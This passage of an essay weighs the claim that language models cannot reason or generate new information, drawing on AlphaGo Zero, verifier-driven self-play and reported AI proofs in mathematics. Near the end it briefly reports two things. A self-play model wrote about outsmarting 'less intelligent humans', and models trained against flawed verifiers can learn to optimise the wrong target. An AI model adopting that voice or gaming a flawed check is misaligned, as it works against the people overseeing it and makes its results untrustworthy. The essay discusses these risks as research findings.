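Newer models have overcome at least one similar failure. Montañez refers to a 2025 Apple paper on the "illusion of thinking", which reported that models' accuracy collapsed under surprisingly simple conditions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI says in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* that models from GPT-5.5 onwards no longer have this problem. The car wash question was still hard for most models in early 2026. Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* reports that only 11 of the 53 passed a version of it. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive. Developers have released much stronger models since then.

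Many current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and some research supports Montañez's suspicion that they reach their answers in a different way. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Subbarao Kambhampati's lab at Arizona State University replaced a model's correct steps with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not get worse. Kambhampati hypothesizes that models do something between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. Bubeck, however, says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would.

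### Can a physical cause also be a logical ground?

The premise that one mechanism produces both successes and failures is true in the weak sense that the same network produces every answer, just as the same brain produces a person's sound proofs and careless mistakes. But one network can contain several procedures. Zenil, who is not enthusiastic about language models, accepts that neural systems can implement algorithms. A model might therefore add numbers by a proper method and answer questions about car washes by association. Its mistake about the car wash would then be weak evidence about its arithmetic, and researchers would need separate evidence for each skill.

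Montañez writes that models cannot reason in the formal sense "given their current feed-forward, cause-and-effect mechanism". This combines two objections. One is that models rely on statistics, a reliance that experiments can measure and engineers can reduce. The other is that they operate by cause and effect, which is true of every physical machine, however well it performs.

A proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, shows why the difference matters. Given P and "if P then Q", it accepts Q, whether that conclusion has come up many times before or never. Montañez describes human inference in almost the same words. Yet electric currents cause everything the checker does. Its designers arranged those causes to follow the rules of logic, so the physical and logical explanations of its output are both correct.

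He could reply that the checker doesn't grasp its premises and that its logic belongs to the people who built it. In his account, a person concludes Q on grasping that the premises are true. That may well be a real difference, but then the checker lacks understanding, and its running on physical causes doesn't explain why. If physical causes exclude logical grounds, and brains also work by physical causes, then people can't reason from logical grounds either. Lewis used the distinction between physical causes and logical grounds to argue that human reason cannot be wholly a product of nature. Someone who agrees with Lewis has a basis for treating people and machines differently, much as Amigo does with free will.

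The two objections also require different evidence. If machines cannot reason because they operate by cause and effect, the car wash conversation is irrelevant, since even a machine that never made a mistake would not be reasoning. If they cannot reason because they rely on statistics, such failures support his argument, but their disappearance would count against it, and his concession about GSM-Symbolic weakens his case.

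Montañez anticipates the objection that people use mental shortcuts too. He answers that people are not reasoning validly when they use them, whereas a language model has only shortcuts. He adds that anyone who concludes that humans cannot reason at all has refuted their own argument. This is a good answer to someone who denies that anybody reasons, but not to a critic who accepts that people reason and asks how he knows that models never do. More than a quarter of the people in Wunderlich's test gave the wrong answer, and it would be absurd to infer that they cannot reason. To show that models have only shortcuts, Montañez would need evidence about how they reach their correct answers.

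Models might still produce new knowledge for people even if he is right that they do not reason. He asks for an unbroken "chain of provenance" that leads from true premises to true conclusions by valid steps. A written proof sets out those steps, and a reader can check them without knowing how a person or model came up with them.

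## Does the argument rule out machine creativity and discovery?

At the COSM conference in October 2019, the inventor Ray Kurzweil said that the program AlphaGo Zero had needed no instructions to beat humans at the board game Go. On the panel that followed, Montañez disagreed, saying that a human "must define the incentive structure" and encode the assumptions for such a system to work, according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer — or Impossible?*

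The article's reporter, Denyse O'Leary, then paraphrases the argument, writing that programmers must define both the goal and the outcome, and that the goal is theirs rather than the machine's. That goes further than the sentence she quotes. The designers of AlphaGo Zero defined what counts as a win, but not which moves lead to one.

### What people gave AlphaGo Zero

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind described the program in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017). Its neural network takes a board position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to explore 1,600 continuations, and this search usually finds better moves than the network alone. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner. Training then shifts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the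 search rated highly, and its estimates of who will win towards the actual result.

The network began with random settings, so it played almost at random at first. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

People supplied the rules and scoring, the search procedure, a network design suited to a grid, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go board does not change the value of a position. They supplied no human games and no advice on strategy. Montañez's quoted sentence is therefore correct and fits his theorems, in which the rules of the game count as an information resource. But the rules fill a page or two and do not explain how to play well, which the program worked out by computation.

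Montañez also told the panel that "our systems are only as good as the data that goes into them". He was talking about bias, and his example was an Amazon hiring system that disadvantaged women. The remark is reasonable for a system that learns from past decisions, but it doesn't hold for AlphaGo Zero, which started with data from nearly random games and became far better than the players in them.

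### Was AlphaGo creative?

Robert Marks, Dembski's co-author and then the director of the Bradley Center, has made a stronger claim than Montañez. In Mind Matters' *Does Creativity Just Mean Bigger Data?* (2021), he says that a surprising move the original AlphaGo made against Lee in 2016 was not creative, though many people called it that. His reason is that DeepMind had trained AlphaGo to play Go and it was playing Go. He relies on the Lovelace test, by the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord, which a program passes if it does something outside the explanation or intent of its programmer. Marks says no AI has ever passed.

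Researchers more often define creativity as producing things that are new and valuable, and the move easily meets that definition. Ventura and Brown use the same definition in *Creativity as Search for Small, Interesting Programs* and note that Lee himself credited AlphaGo with creativity because its choices were novel and useful.

The result of Marks's test depends heavily on how broadly one describes the programmer's intent. If the intent "to play Go" covers every good move, then the intent "to write a string quartet" covers everything in a commissioned quartet, and its composer was not creative either. If the intent has to be more specific, AlphaGo exceeded it, since its programmers could not play at Lee's level and would not have chosen the move themselves.

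Montañez's reply to Kurzweil doesn't depend on this dispute. A human can define the incentive for a creative act, for example by offering a prize for a proof.

### How a verifier adds information

AlphaGo Zero improved by training on its own games because the rules of Go determined who had won. In mathematics, a proof checker can similarly determine whether a proof is valid. If only one in 1,024 of a model's proposed proofs is valid, the checker raises the probability of selecting a valid one from 1/1,024 to 1. This is a 1,024-fold improvement over picking at random, so each acceptance carries 10 bits of selection. The process takes computing time, since each success requires 1,024 attempts on average.

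Developers can then train the model on the accepted proofs. If one proposal in 32 is now valid, the model has gained 5 bits, and the checker has to supply only the other 5. Selection alone can't reinforce a proof that the model never proposes, so the model must already have some chance of success. That chance can be very small if there is enough computing power to keep trying.

None of this conflicts with Montañez's theorems, in which the checker counts as an information resource. The people who write a checker set out the rules of valid inference once, and the program can then select proofs of statements that nobody had thought of when they wrote it.

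Zhao, Wu and colleagues went further in *Absolute Zero* (2025) by removing human-written problems from this stage of training. They had one language model write and solve small programming puzzles. To solve a puzzle, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. A Python interpreter ran the code to check the answer.

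The model gets a reward for each correct solution. It also gets one for setting puzzles that it can solve sometimes but not always, and this reward is larger for harder puzzles. Information theory gives a reason for the second reward, because the checker's verdict carries no information if the model always succeeds or always fails at a puzzle. A verdict that is equally likely to be positive or negative carries 1 bit, while one that is negative 1,023 times in 1,024 carries only about 0.01 bits on average.

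Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, and a single example program that returns its input. Training raised the model's average score on three coding tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although all the training puzzles were about code. The starting model had already learned from a great deal of human text, but its later gains required no new human examples.

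### Two unexpected answers in mathematics

In late 2026, AI systems settled two well-known mathematical problems, and both answers went against what at least some specialists had expected.

The first problem is how fast matrices, which are tables of numbers, can be multiplied. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found one that takes about n^2.81 operations, and by 2024 researchers had lowered the exponent to about 2.371. Many expected the best possible exponent, written ω, to be 2. It can't be lower, because the product has n² entries. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released an AI-generated proof on 24 November 2026 that ω is exactly 9/4. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.76, compared with 4 for an exponent of 2.

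OpenAI had released the faster method's half of the result, ω ≤ 9/4, in October. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, re-proved it more simply, and their version makes it easier to see what was new. Researchers in this field describe a multiplication problem by a tensor, a three-dimensional table of numbers. A central step in OpenAI's proof is a principle for adding up the contributions of blocks within a tensor, even when the blocks share one of its three dimensions. Doğan and colleagues apply their form of it to a small tensor that Strassen published in 1987, and obtain

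n + 1 ≥ (2n)^(ω/3)

for every n. Setting n = 3 gives 6^(ω/3) ≤ 4, so ω is at most about 2.321. That one line improves on the figure of 2.371 that experts had reached after decades of work. The tensor had been in print for almost forty years, and nobody had noticed that it could yield so much.

The full bound comes from tensors for multiplying polynomials. By the same principle, a^(4/3) is at most (2a − 1)^(3/ω) for every whole number a. This holds as a grows only if 4/3 ≤ 3/ω, which means ω ≤ 9/4.

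The November paper shows that no method can do better. According to Maier, the 111-page proof works by contradiction. A faster algorithm would make it possible to repeatedly compress certain networks, including networks that test whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem shows that these networks cannot become that small. OpenAI also formalised the value of the exponent in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check.

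The second result settles the invariant subspace problem. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. The problem is whether, similarly, every bounded linear operator on a separable infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some closed subspace other than zero and the whole space into itself. Such spaces are important in mathematical physics.

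Some specialists had believed they could prove that the answer to the invariant subspace problem was yes. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recalls that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced such a proof in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. Per Enflo posted another in 2023. In November, *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026) still described the problem as open. On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, which constructs an operator with no nontrivial closed invariant subspace, so the answer is no.

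An internal research model found the argument on 14 November, and Anthropic's researchers then confirmed it and worked with Claude on the wording. Nine days earlier, while working on the proof, Claude had read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on a weaker version of the problem. OpenAI's construction keeps the blocks of its operator separate, while Claude's links copies of the same block through small disturbances. One AI system built on the output of another and got further. The experiments on model collapse found that models got worse when they imitated earlier output, but here the model was working towards a proof and could check whether it had succeeded.

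Go Check Yourself (2026), in *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem on ℓ²*, reports an outside check of the formal proof. The auditors rebuilt it from the source files, ran it through three proof checkers, and confirmed that the formal statement is about Hilbert spaces. They also deleted the condition that the subspaces be closed. Deleting it makes the statement false, and the altered version failed.

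Both results are new and valuable, so they are creative by the usual definition. They also count against the idea that a model can only return the prevailing opinion in its training text, because that opinion favored an exponent of 2 for matrix multiplication. They don't show whether the models understood what they had proved, which is the question Montañez raises in his account of reasoning.

### If the axioms already imply the theorem

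Montañez could accept both results without changing his position. A defender could argue that the axioms of mathematics already imply every theorem, so a proof adds no information to them. People also posed the questions, wrote the mathematics the models learned from, and built the proof checkers, so the defender could conclude that the models only extracted what people had put in.

The record does show a large human contribution. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of results from an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the release covered 372 of about 4,000 open problems that the model had been given. OpenAI described 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. People chose to give the model these problems. Only ten of the proofs came with OpenAI's prompts,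 so outsiders cannot tell how much guidance the model received for the rest.

But the same argument applies to human mathematicians. They also prove what the axioms already imply, usually after years of reading other people's work, and often to answer questions someone else posed, as Gallardo and Cowen tried to do with the invariant subspace problem. If they had solved it, nobody would have said they had created no information just because the answer followed from the axioms.

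Implying a proof is also very different from having one. A short program could list every possible text in order of length, pass each to a proof checker, and stop at the first proof of a given theorem. In a sense that program already contains the proof, but for any interesting theorem it would never finish in practice. To give an idea of the scale, Ventura and Brown estimate that only about one in 10^655,980 of all possible 410-page books consists entirely of English words, even if the sentences don't have to make sense.

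They conclude that creativity cannot be a direct search through all possible works. Drawing on earlier research by Mondol and Brown, they look for creativity in things that have a short description but take a long time to compute. A hard proof is a good example, since the axioms and the theorem's statement are short but finding the proof takes an enormous amount of work. The idea is close to that of Finzi and colleagues, who measure information for a reasoner with limited time.

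Ventura and Brown do not think language models can be creative in this sense. They call language modelling a likely "creative dead-end" because it teaches a model to reproduce the distribution of existing works. That worry is reasonable for a model that only imitates, but much weaker for one that developers also train or run against a verifier, since the verifier accepts a correct proof whether or not it resembles the training data.

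People still make more of the choices. Mathematicians decide which questions matter and invent concepts that make new questions possible, whereas OpenAI's model was given a list of questions. The difference is one of degree, because the model in *Absolute Zero* set its own puzzles, although people had written the reward that guided it. People also contribute after a machine has found a proof. OpenAI's October argument showed that faster matrix multiplication methods exist but didn't construct them, and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) showed how to build them.

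### Self-improving AI and its risks

Marks says AI will never design better AI. In his Mind Matters interview, he argues that such a system would go beyond its programmer's original intent and therefore be creative, but that AI cannot be creative. But if developers set out to build a system that improves AI, its success falls within their intent. By Marks's own test, the system would not count as creative, so his argument would give no reason to think it impossible.

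The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence raises a different objection in *Perpetual Motion, Superintelligence and the Inaccessible Game* (2025), comparing the promise of a superintelligence singularity to that of a car that needs no fuel. He is trying to support the comparison with a theory linking information to thermodynamics, which he says is far from complete. Montañez's phrase "perpetual information machines" suggests a similar comparison.

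The comparison to a perpetual motion machine works for a closed system, such as a model that trains only on its own unchecked text. An AI system that can run experiments, call verifiers or collect new data isn't closed, just as a car that burns fuel isn't a perpetual motion machine. In AI research, a developer or a program can readily get feedback by training a modified model and measuring whether it performs better. *¿Puede una inteligencia artificial reescribirse a sí misma?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) describes recent work by researchers from several American universities, who report a language model that improves by rewriting its own weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

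Conservation of information therefore sets no general ceiling on self-improvement. Practical limits are more likely to come from the cost of computing and the quality of the available checks. The tech writer George Gilder has observed that AI does well at games because there "the map is the territory", meaning that the rules always work. Proofs have a similar advantage. In medicine, a trial may take years to show whether an idea was right, and a computer model of the body may be wrong.

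A poor check also creates a risk. Yi and colleagues found that a model trained on verified data eventually takes on its verifier's errors, and a system that improves quickly against a flawed measure may become very good at the wrong thing. Having a human define the incentive doesn't prevent this, since the human may define it badly. Zhao and colleagues reported an "uh-oh moment" in their self-play experiment, when a version built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B wrote about outsmarting intelligent machines and less intelligent humans. One odd passage is weak evidence of danger, but it shows that a checker for code puzzles tests only the answers, not the rest of a model's output.

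Montañez does not appear to have drawn any conclusion about catastrophic risk from his theorems. The Mind Matters report on the 2019 panel does not quote him on the subject. He said at Baylor in 2018 that fears of a machine takeover were premature, but this was a judgement about timing, which his theorems do not address.
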